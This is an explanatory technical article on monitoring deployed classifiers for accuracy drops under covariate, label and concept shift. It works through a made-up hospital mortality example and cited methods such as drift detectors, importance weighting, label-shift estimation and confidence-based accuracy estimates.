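# Monitoring a deployed classifier's accuracy and triggering diagnosis when it drops

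## What is monitored and what can change after deployment

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as card payments into fraudulent and legitimate, X-rays into normal and abnormal, or patients into those likely to die soon and the rest. Its developers fit it to past cases whose correct class, or label, they know. They then measure how often it is right on other cases from the same period, and put it into use. The new cases it classifies may differ from the old ones in ways that make it wrong more often. Monitoring means checking, during use, whether the classifier is still as accurate as it was at the start. The obvious method is to compare its predictions with the correct labels, but in many applications the labels arrive weeks or months late, cost money, or never arrive.

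Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a classifier that predicts, a day after admission, which hospital patients will die within 14 days. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained the classifier on admissions from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its deployment on admissions from 2019 and 2020.

Their model takes 91 inputs, mostly laboratory results and administrative data. The definitions here need only one input, a blood test whose result is either high or normal. The hospital's classifier predicts death when the result is high and survival when it is normal. Before deploying it, the hospital tests it on 1,000 patients whose data were not used in training. Of these, 200 have a high result, and 160 of them die; 800 have a normal result, and 40 of them die. These figures are made up, with a death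 rate far above that of an ordinary ward, to keep the arithmetic easy. The classifier is wrong about the 40 patients who survive with a high result and the 40 who die with a normal one. Its accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is therefore 92%, and its error rate is 8%. The 1,000 patients are the hospital's reference data, which are labelled cases from before or at deployment on which it knows the classifier's normal accuracy.

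Risk is a more general measure than the error rate. For an input x with label y and prediction f(x), a loss function ℓ measures how bad the prediction is. The risk is the expected loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate, 0.08 here. If a hospital instead assigns a loss of 5 to a missed death and 1 to a needless warning, the risk is (5 × 40 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.24.

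### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), between the reference data and current use. It is harmful if it raises the risk by more than a stated tolerance, say two percentage points of error, and otherwise benign. The joint distribution factors as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

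In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Suppose the ward starts to admit sicker patients, so that 400 in 1,000 have a high result, and 80% of patients with a high result still die. The classifier is still wrong about 20% of these patients and 5% of the others, but because more patients now have a high result, its accuracy drops to 89%. If the ward admits healthier patients instead, with 100 high results in 1,000, accuracy rises to 93.5%. But missed deaths also rise, from 40 to 45, and the weighted risk goes from 0.24 to 0.245, so whether a shift does harm depends on the loss as well as the data.

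In concept shift, the probability of a label given the input changes, whether or not the inputs also change. For example, a new treatment might halve the deaths among the 200 patients with a high result, from 160 to 80. The classifier still predicts death for all 200, so it is now wrong about 120 of them and its accuracy falls to 84%.

In label shift, the class frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give seasonal influenza as an example: more people have it in winter, but the illness looks the same. Suppose deaths in the hospital double to 400 in 1,000 patients, while 80% of those who die and 5% of those who survive still have a high result. Accuracy is then 89%, and 91% of patients with a high result now die, so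 the meaning of a high result has changed too. Strictly, this label shift is also a concept shift, but a simple one, because the new death rate alone determines the other changes.

Terms vary between authors, many of whom say "drift" where others say "shift". Dolin and colleagues use "concept drift" only for cases in which the input distribution stays the same. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) call a change in p(y | x) "real" drift, whether or not p(x) also changes, and a change in p(x) "virtual" drift.

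A fault in the hospital's own computers fits none of these descriptions neatly. Suppose a broken link to the laboratory causes half of the high results to be recorded as normal. Nothing has happened to the patients, but the data now show 120 deaths among the 900 patients with a "normal" result, so the fault looks like a concept shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the population from a change in how the data pipeline records it, and notes that both can produce the same observed shift.

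| Situation, per 1,000 patients | High results on record | Deaths | Wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 200 | 200 | 80 | 92% |
| Sicker patients (covariate shift) | 400 | 350 | 110 | 89% |
| Healthier patients (covariate shift) | 100 | 125 | 65 | 93.5% |
| New treatment (concept shift) | 200 | 120 | 160 | 84% |
| Deaths double (label shift) | 350 | 400 | 110 | 89% |
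| Half of high results recorded as normal | 100 | 200 | 140 | 86% |

The recorded blood results are the same, 100 high and 900 normal, whether patients are healthier or the link is broken, but the classifier has improved in the first case and become much worse in the second.

Of the changes in the table, the new treatment is the hardest to detect. Suppose doctors start using it on 1 March and accuracy falls from 92% to 84% that day. The blood results look the same as in February, the classifier still warns about one patient in five, and the wards see fewer deaths, which nobody would take as a sign of trouble. The outcomes of the first day's patients are not complete until 15 March.

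Real drops in performance can be subtler. Clinical studies often measure them in AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher score than one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive-care patients admitted between 2008 and 2010 and applied them to patients from 2017 to 2019. Of the four prediction tasks, sepsis had the largest drop in AUROC, at 0.090. In a scenario of 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, this meant about one additional missed case, which is easy to overlook on a ward but adds up over years. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that changes in how many BNP and D-dimer blood tests one hospital ran were associated with a drop of 0.12 in AUROC for patients with respiratory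 disease. An upgrade of the troponin test at two other hospitals produced no detectable shift, a difference that would have been hard to predict.

### Why labels come late or not at all

In the mortality example, the delay is inherent in the prediction, since nobody can know on day 3 whether a patient will survive to day 14. Leest and colleagues describe similar delays in business. A bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a loan default only months after making the loan.

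Labels that arrive early can also mislead. The hospital learns of a death at once but can confirm survival only on day 14. If it scored predictions as labels arrived, it would at first see only deaths, and the classifier gets just 80% of those right even in the reference data. Accuracy would seem to have fallen from 92% to 80% although nothing had changed. Scoring only patients whose 14 days are over avoids this problem.

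Other labels have to be created by people. In medicine, the trusted labels come from a clinician who reads the patient's chart or a pathologist who confirms the diagnosis, and *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) treats their cost and slowness as the central obstacle to statistically valid monitoring. Automation can also remove a check that routine work used to provide. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that when software reports an X-ray alone, there is no radiologist's reading to compare with the software's, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection.

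Accuracy on a random audit is a fair estimate of accuracy on all cases. By contrast, a lender sees repayment only from the people it lent to, whom its classifier rated as safe, and their record is little evidence about the applicants it turned away. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) therefore separates this selective feedback from audits that choose cases independently of the data.

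*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, raises a worse problem for clinical systems: the prediction may change the outcome. If a doctor responds to a warning by moving the patient to intensive care and the patient lives, the record shows a false positive. Withholding warnings from a comparison group would show what happens without them, but ethics or regulation may rule that out. The review also describes a cheaper substitute for expert labels, which is to have a language model extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. These labels also contain errors, so the operator has a second system to monitor.

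### From signal to repair

A signal is a number that the monitoring system computes from each batch of recent cases. It may need no labels, as with the share of high blood results. An alarm is the decision that the signal has moved too far. It is a false alarm if the risk is still within tolerance. The detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a harmful change and the alarm. After an alarm, the operator checks for a drop in accuracy by measuring it directly. This confirmation step uses part of the label budget, which is the number of cases for which the operator can pay to learn the correct label. If accuracy has fallen, the operator diagnoses what kind of change occurred and where, then chooses a repair based on that diagnosis.

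The broken laboratory link lowers the share of high results from 20% to 10%, which sets off the alarm. Staff check the predictions for 200 recent patients whose 14 days have passed and find about 28 wrong, when they would expect 16. Someone traces the missing high results to the link and fixes it. Retraining the classifier on the faulty records would have been a mistake.

Dolin and colleagues propose a somewhat different order: test for a shift in the data, then for a loss of performance, then for the patient groups it affects, and only then collect new labels to recalibrate the model. They concede that the performance test needs labels and list label scarcity as an open problem. If the first test checks only the inputs, it would also miss the new treatment of 1 March, and the performance test would never run.

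Much confusion about monitoring comes from treating four questions as one: whether the inputs changed, whether accuracy fell, why it fell, and what to do. Answering one often doesn't answer the next. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Its drift detector picked up the change in the data after some delay, but the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. That average covered 14 conditions, and the paper's simulated shifts showed that it can hide a loss on one of them. Performance can also fall without a detected change in the inputs, at least in simulation. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70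 while tests on its most important inputs found no significant shift.

A change in a classifier's outputs does not show whether its accuracy has changed. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model as the pandemic began. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure accuracy. The model may have become worse, or many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them, a defensible decision that did not depend on knowing whether accuracy had fallen.

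More often, the right action depends on the cause. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo et al., 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. The remedy is to replace the camera if it has degraded, or to collect new images and retrain if the airport is unfamiliar.

### Early detectors

Research on the problem developed around data streams, in which a label follows soon after each prediction. The survey by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues credits concept drift to papers from 1986 and 1996 and describes a loop of predicting, diagnosing and updating. "Diagnosing" there means only receiving the label and computing the loss, without finding a cause.

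*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced one of the best-known stream detectors. After i labelled cases with error rate p, the detector computes the standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i) and stores the values p_min and s_min at which p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min, then trains a new model on the cases since the warning. On one artificial stream with abrupt changes in the labelling rule, a neural network had a final error of 0.2% with the detector and 35.1% without it.

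That experiment supplied every label immediately. Suppose the hospital applies the method after 1,000 labelled patients at 8% error, admits 100 patients a week, and then adopts the new treatment. If errors come at their expected rate, the warning comes after about 120 labelled patients and the declaration of drift after about 280. Admitting 280 patients takes nearly three weeks, and the last of their labels arrive two weeks later, by which time the degraded classifier has made predictions for some 480 patients. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a detector that used labels fired soon after the decline began if labels were instant, but never fired within the simulated period if they were delayed by months to years.

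In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) wrote that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", and they looked for warning signs in the inputs alone, without labels. They used two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. These tests work poorly on raw images, so the team first reduced each image to a few numbers. Using the classifier's own class probabilities, with a separate test on each, worked best overall. Across simulated shifts in two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), this method detected 47% of the shifts when given 100 new images and 79% when given 10,000.

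Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. On photographs of objects from different angles, the test correctly detected a shift that did not hurt the classifier's accuracy. It even detected one between the official training and test sets of MNIST, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To separate harmful shifts from benign ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to pick out the images most typical of the new data, then checked the original classifier against the true labels of those images. They acknowledged that assuming true labels are available in deployment is a strong assumption, though they needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

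## Which accuracy drops unlabelled data can reveal

Rabanser and colleagues needed a few true labels to tell harmful shifts from benign ones. An operator with no labels can sometimes work out the classifier's accuracy, but only by assuming something about how the data have changed.

### Harmful and benign shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, express harm as a comparison of two risks. If R_ref(f) is the classifier's risk on the reference distribution, R_cur(f) its risk in current use, and ε ≥ 0 the tolerance, a shift is harmful when

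R_cur(f) > R_ref(f) + ε

so a shift that improves accuracy counts as benign. The arrival of sicker patients, which raises the hospital's error from 8% to 11%, is harmful if the tolerance is two percentage points and benign if it is four. The operator can also express the tolerance as a relative increase, or replace it with a fixed limit such as 80% accuracy.

If the data keep drifting, there is no single current risk to compare, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use the running risk, the average expected loss over all cases since monitoring began. A late rise in error increases this average slowly. If the error rate is 8% for the first 1,000 patients and 16% from then on, the running risk passes 10% only after another 334 patients.

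Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a label shift does not determine whether it is harmful. In one simulation, two classes form round clouds of points with centres four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The error of the best classifier for the old shares rises from 2.1% to 3.0%, which is benign at a tolerance of two percentage points. If the centres are only two standard deviations apart, the same label shift raises the error from 13.9% to 22.1%.

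### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose the hospital's monitor uses no labels from after deployment. It receives the recorded blood results and the predictions and confidence scores that the classifier computes from them. It also has the labelled reference data, which do not change after deployment. The probability that the monitor raises an alarm therefore depends only on the distribution of the current blood results.

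Compare two possible versions of March. In one, nothing changes, and in the other, doctors adopt the new treatment and the classifier's error doubles from 8% to 16%. In both, 200 patients in 1,000 have a high blood result. The monitor receives data from the same distribution either way, so it raises alarms equally often. If it raises a false alarm in 5% of months when nothing changes, it also raises an alarm in only 5% of months when doctors adopt the treatment. Similarly, any single estimate of accuracy is off by at least four percentage points in one of the two cases. Data from more patients would not help, because even the exact input distribution would not distinguish the two cases.

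A count of deaths on the ward would distinguish the two cases, since there are 200 in one and 120 in the other, but that count is information about labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists other signals that lenders and payment firms can watch, such as the volume of manual reviews and early signs of the outcome. These can respond to a concept shift that doesn't change the inputs, to the extent that they reflect the correct label.

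Solozobov also added artificial shifts to 1.37 million loan records from the lender Lending Club and ran four label-free monitors on them, tracking the inputs, the credit scores, and the entropy and confidence of the predictions. When only the relation between inputs and labels changed, none of the four monitors moved in any time window. This was inevitable, because identical inputs give identical statistics, and Solozobov presents the result as a structural check rather than a discovery.

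*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) formalises this argument. Let p be the reference distribution and q the current one. The paper's Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions, p(x, y) and q(x) determine accuracy if and only if they determine q(y | x). If they do determine q(y | x), the error of any classifier can be computed from q(x) and q(y | x). For the other direction, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two different versions of q(y | x) fit everything the operator knows. Consider a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first version makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes class 1 less likely. Its error is strictly higher under the first version, so the operator's knowledge does not determine its accuracy.

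The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the argument. For a particular classifier, changes in q(y | x) can have opposite effects on accuracy that cancel out. For example, if 20 fewer patients die in each of the hospital's two groups, the classifier makes 20 more mistakes about patients with high results and 20 fewer about the rest, so its accuracy stays at 92%. An operator who could rule out every change except those that cancel out would know the accuracy without knowing q(y | x), but it is hard to think of a real case where this is possible.

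Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift, and that each method depends on an assumption, "perhaps unstated". This includes methods that use the classifier's confidence scores, such as their own. Alarms also depend on assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers guarantees for a label-free monitor, but only "under certain assumptions".

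### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Covariate shift is one assumption that restores an answer. If q(y | x) = p(y | x), the current risk is

R_cur(f) = Σ q(x) p(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ p(x, y) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sums run over all inputs and labels. The right-hand side is an average over the reference distribution, with each case weighted by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The operator knows the losses on the reference data and can estimate the ratio from inputs alone. This method is called importance weighting.

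In the hospital's reference data, 20% of patients have a high result. For every 1,000 patients, the classifier is wrong about 40 with a high result and 40 with a normal one. When sicker patients arrive, 40% have a high result, so each mistake on a patient with a high result is weighted by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each mistake on a patient with a normal result by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted total is 40 × 2 + 40 × 0.75 = 110 mistakes per 1,000 patients, which gives the correct accuracy of 89%.

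With one yes-or-no input, the operator can find the ratio by counting. With 91 inputs, a common approach is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell current cases from reference cases. If the two sets are equally large and the domain classifier gives a case an 80% probability of being current, the estimated ratio for that case is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Errors in these probabilities carry over into the accuracy estimate.

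The method also needs overlap: every kind of input the classifier now receives must occur in the reference data. Suppose 10% of current patients are children and the reference data contain only adults. The hospital then has no evidence about the classifier's error on children. If the classifier is right about 92% of the adults, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 82.8% to 92.8%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate a more severe case. Half of the points lie near the centre of a circle and half near its edge, and the classifier must distinguish the two groups. In the reference data, the edge points come from only a third of the circle, so a straight line separates the classes well. In the current data, they come from all around the circle, and the line misclassifies many of them. The rule for labelling points never changes, so this is a pure covariate shift. But a third of the current points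 lie in places with almost no reference data, so reweighting gives almost no information about the error there.

The estimate can also be unreliable when the reference data contain few patients like the current ones. Suppose nursing-home residents make up 5 of the 1,000 reference patients but 200 of every 1,000 patients now. Reweighting then counts each of the five 40 times, so one extra mistake among them raises the estimated error by four percentage points.

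In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) define the overlap as the inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold α in both the reference and the current data. They need a threshold because a bell curve never reaches zero, so with α = 0 any two would overlap everywhere. Since densities are hard to estimate for complex inputs, they use a domain classifier and treat the current inputs that it misclassifies as reference inputs as the overlap. An operator can run this check without labels, but it does not test whether the labels in the overlap still follow the old pattern.

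Importance weighting can estimate performance less accurately than assuming no change if the relationship between inputs and labels changes. Leest and colleagues tested it on a classifier that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will stop renewing their subscriptions. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of actual departures that the classifier catches. When they made less active users more common, the importance-weighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. Next they simulated a failed link between two data tables, which set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. Importance weighting was then off by 0.16, and assuming no change by only 0.09. In the reference data, users with no recorded activity had stopped listening and were likely to leave, but after the fault, many users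 with no recorded activity were still listening as usual.

Leest and colleagues also tried a method that assumes the opposite, that recorded inputs have changed while the outcomes behind them have not. Its estimate was off by only 0.05 after the fault, but by 0.41 when behaviour really changed.

### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers train it in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. For several months it labels about 0.1% of patients positive, but in January it labels 5% positive. Label shift is a natural assumption if there is an epidemic, as it was for seasonal influenza.

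Under label shift, q(x | y) = p(x | y). The prediction ŷ = f(x) depends only on x, so q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y): the classifier still catches the same share of sick patients and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. By the law of total probability,

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y),

where the sum runs over the classes. The operator can count how often the classifier makes each prediction, which gives q(ŷ). The reference data give p(ŷ | y), whose values form the classifier's confusion matrix. Only the class frequencies q(y) are unknown, and there are as many equations as classes.

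The hospital's classifier warns about 80% of the patients who die and 5% of those who survive. Suppose warnings rise from 20% to 35% of patients. The new death rate π solves

0.35 = 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π),

so π = 0.40. The classifier misses a fifth of these deaths, or 8% of all patients, and wrongly warns about 5% of the survivors, or 3% of all patients. Its accuracy is therefore 89%, which the hospital has worked out without a single new label.

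The reference data must include examples of every current class, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this means the classifier must flag sick and healthy patients at different rates. If these conditions are met, the method can work even when the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. Epidemiologists were using a forerunner of the method in 1966.

However, a weak classifier magnifies errors. The hospital's classifier flags patients who die and patients who survive at rates 75 percentage points apart, so an error of one point in the measured warning rate moves the estimated death rate by 1.3 points. If it flagged 30% of those who die and 20% of those who survive, the same error would move the estimate by 10 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that slight errors in the confusion matrix can grow in the same way. If the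 classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all, the equations have no unique solution.

The greater danger is that the assumption is false. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that during an epidemic, a disease's symptoms may change along with its frequency, because of mutations or partly effective vaccines. Suppose the pneumonia classifier used to catch 80% of cases and wrongly flag 0.02% of healthy patients. It flags 5% of patients in January, which gives an estimate that 6.2% have pneumonia. If the new strain leaves fainter signs and the classifier now catches only 40% of cases, the true figure is 12.5%, but the method still gives 6.2%.

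Occasionally the equation gives an impossible result, which in a large enough sample rules out label shift. For example, if the hospital's warnings fell to 3% of patients, the equation would give a death rate of −2.7%.

Later work has mostly kept the assumption and refined the estimation. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares the matrix method with maximum likelihood, which treats the classifier's predicted probabilities as correct. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) builds on the same system of equations.

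### What happens when the assumption is wrong

A hospital that sees only blood results could apply either correction. The table applies both to the made-up changes from the hospital example.

| Situation, per 1,000 patients | High results on record | True accuracy | Estimate assuming covariate shift | Estimate assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients (covariate shift) | 400 | 89% | 89% | 88% |
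| Healthier patients (covariate shift) | 100 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 94% |
| Deaths double (label shift) | 350 | 89% | 89.8% | 89% |
| New treatment (concept shift) | 200 | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| Half of high results recorded as normal | 100 | 86% | 93.5% | 94% |

Garg and colleagues prove for a simple two-class problem that the two assumptions always give different errors for the same inputs. With the hospital's figures, choosing the wrong assumption puts the accuracy estimate off by at most a percentage point. The large mistakes come from changes that fit neither assumption. Both methods completely miss the drop in accuracy caused by the new treatment, and both wrongly show accuracy rising when the laboratory link breaks.

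Knowing what causes what can help an operator choose between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift. Lipton and colleagues cite a rule that covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes, and label shift suits predicting causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. The rule does not settle the hospital's case, because a high blood result and a death may both be effects of the same illness. Podkopaev and Ramdas call both assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic.

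### Similar input shifts with opposite effects

Cao (2026) gives an example with real census data in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, a study of when to pay for labels. Cao trained a classifier to predict income from 2018 survey records in California and applied it unchanged elsewhere. The classifier's error in California was 17.1%, and Cao set the limit for harm at 20.1%. To measure the input shift, Cao rescaled a few summary features of the inputs and computed how far their average had moved.

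Cao also trained a second model, again only on Californian data, to predict when the classifier would be wrong. The last column of the table gives the error rates this model implies.

| Place | Size of input shift | Actual error | Error predicted without local labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.02 | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Washington, DC | 0.76 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Montana | 0.75 | 25.4% | 18.7% |
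| West Virginia | 0.73 | 28.0% | 17.8% |
| South Dakota | 0.68 | 27.8% | 18.6% |
| Oklahoma | 0.49 | 23.0% | 17.5% |

Washington, DC has the largest input shift and the lowest error. An alarm based on shift size that is sensitive enough to go off for South Dakota would also go off for DC, even though the classifier is more accurate there than where it was trained. An alarm based on predicted error would avoid that false alarm, but it would miss all four harmful shifts, because every predicted error is below the 20.1% limit.

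The second model gives correct results elsewhere only if the classifier's chance of being wrong about a given kind of person is the same as in California. Perhaps the same job and schooling bring lower pay in South Dakota, which would be a concept shift. The second model may also have been too simple, or trained on too few Californians who resemble South Dakotans. Cao chose the places partly by their error and input shift, using separate records, so the table can't be used to estimate how often a shift of this size does harm.

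### A failure that leaves the inputs alone

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* describes a simulated change that the inputs could not reveal. The classifier used data from a survey about mental health among technology workers to predict whether a person had sought treatment. It relied heavily on one answer, whether mental health problems interfered with the person's work. The researchers fitted a causal model to the survey and used it to generate new respondents. Over 20 steps, they weakened the link between that answer and seeking treatment by up to half, as if people had begun to treat themselves. They did not change how the causal model generated the inputs.

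Precision fell below the researchers' limit of 0.70 once the link had weakened by about 35%, though that percentage ranged from 21% to 44% across repeated runs. Neither the significance tests on the most important inputs nor a check for unusual combinations of inputs found anything.

One input monitor, which tracked the largest change in any of the 22 inputs, crossed its alarm threshold in 14 of the 21 rounds of testing, starting when precision was still 0.78. The researchers attributed this to sampling noise. The simulation did not change the inputs, so these alarms cannot have been a response to the failure, though an operator might have credited the monitor with catching it.

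A detector used labels to check for a drop of more than 0.05 in precision. The researchers assumed 300 cases a day and 500 cases a step, so each step lasted about 1.7 days. They compared four label delays.

| Label delay | Delay in steps | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Step 6 |
| One week | 4 | Step 10 |
| One month | 18 | None in 20 steps |
| One year | 219 | None in 20 steps |

The two alarms are missing partly because the simulation covered only about five weeks. With a one-month delay, the labels that set off the alarm at step 6 would have arrived at step 24, roughly 40 days after the drift began. With a one-year delay, they would have arrived at step 225.

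## Estimating accuracy from the classifier's confidence scores

Most classifiers compute a probability for each class as well as a prediction. Several methods estimate current accuracy from these probabilities, without needing labels from after deployment. Each assumes that some relationship between the probabilities and the correct labels, measured on the reference data, still holds.

For an input x, let p_k(x) be the probability the classifier gives to class k. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence, s(x) = max_k p_k(x). If it gives a patient a 30% chance of death, it predicts survival with 70% confidence.

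### Average confidence and calibration

The simplest estimate is the average confidence over the n current cases:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ s(x_i).

Suppose the hospital's classifier gives an 80% probability of death after a high blood result and 5% after a normal one, matching the death rates in the reference data. Its confidence is then 80% for patients with a high result and 95% for the others. If 200 of 1,000 patients have high results, its average confidence is 92%, which equals its accuracy. If sicker patients arrive and 400 of 1,000 have high results, its average confidence falls to 89%, which is again its accuracy.

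The estimate is right because the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But they have to be calibrated on the current data, which the operator cannot check without labels. After the new treatment arrives, average confidence stays at 92% while accuracy drops to 84%.

Neural networks are often overconfident even on data like those used to train them. A common remedy is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score z_k for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with

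p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where the temperature T is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing the prediction. If there are two classes and their raw scores differ by 2.2, the confidence is 90% at T = 1 and 75% at T = 2. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, choose the temperature that makes average confidence on the reference data equal to accuracy there. They then apply the same temperature to the current data, which they call "an assumption, not a guarantee".

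### Difference of confidences and ATC

Difference of confidences, or DoC, corrects for overconfidence by subtraction. If A_ref is the accuracy on the reference data, and s̄_ref and s̄_cur are the average confidences on the reference and current data, then

estimated accuracy = A_ref − (s̄_ref − s̄_cur).

Suppose a classifier labels 80% of the reference cases correctly, with an average confidence of 90%. If its average confidence falls to 84%, DoC estimates an accuracy of 74%. The method assumes that the classifier is still overconfident by ten points. If accuracy falls faster than confidence, the estimate is too high. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible version, which resamples the reference data to create artificial shifts and fits a line to learn how much accuracy changes when confidence falls by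 a point.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates error by counting low confidence scores instead of averaging all scores. The operator chooses a threshold t so that the share of reference cases with confidence below t equals the error rate on the reference data. The estimated error on the current data is the share of current cases with confidence below t.

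| | Confidence scores | Number below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reference cases | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.87, 0.82, 0.76, 0.64, 0.55 | 2 |
| Ten current cases | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.68, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52 | 4 |

If the classifier is wrong about two of the ten reference cases, any threshold between 0.64 and 0.76, such as 0.70, works. Four of the ten current scores are below 0.70, so the estimated error is 40%.

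The threshold would be the same if the two mistakes in the reference data were the cases at 0.93 and 0.55 rather than the two with the lowest scores. ATC requires the number of wrong predictions above the threshold to equal the number of right predictions below it, in both the reference data and the current data.

On the same scores, average confidence estimates the error at 23.5% and DoC estimates it at 27.3%. The scores alone are not enough to determine which of the three estimates is closest to the true error.

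ATC also needs enough distinct confidence scores to set a threshold that matches the classifier's error rate. The hospital's one-input classifier produces only two scores, so the share of reference cases below a threshold can only be 0%, 20% or 100%. The closest of these to the classifier's 8% error rate is 0%, and with that threshold ATC would estimate 100% accuracy for any group of patients.

### CBPE and the expected confusion matrix

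Operators often care more about a measure other than accuracy. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), a method from NannyML, a company that makes open-source monitoring software, can estimate other measures as well as accuracy. According to NannyML's *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model*, the software first calibrates the classifier's probabilities on the reference data using isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps the classifier's scores to the observed frequencies. It keeps the original probabilities if the curve does not improve calibration on held-out reference cases.

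The software then fills in a confusion matrix with expected values. If the classifier predicts death with a calibrated confidence of 0.9, the software adds 0.9 to the true positives and 0.1 to the false positives. The table shows this calculation for four patients.

| Prediction | Confidence | True positives | False positives | True negatives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
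| Survival | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Death | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The expected accuracy is (1.6 + 1.4)/4 = 75%. The estimated precision is 1.6/2.0 = 80%, and the estimated recall, the share of deaths that the classifier predicts, is 1.6/2.2 = 73%. To estimate AUROC, the software repeats the calculation for every possible decision threshold.

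With only four patients, the actual accuracy could be very different from 75%. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 30% chance that all four predictions are right. NannyML therefore lists a large enough sample among the method's requirements. The others are calibrated probabilities, no concept shift, and no current inputs from regions the reference data do not cover.

When used to estimate accuracy, CBPE is the average confidence after calibration. Białek and colleagues prove that its error is at most the average calibration error on the current data. If the probabilities are off by three percentage points on average, the accuracy estimate is off by no more than three. However, the operator doesn't know the current calibration error and so can't calculate this bound.

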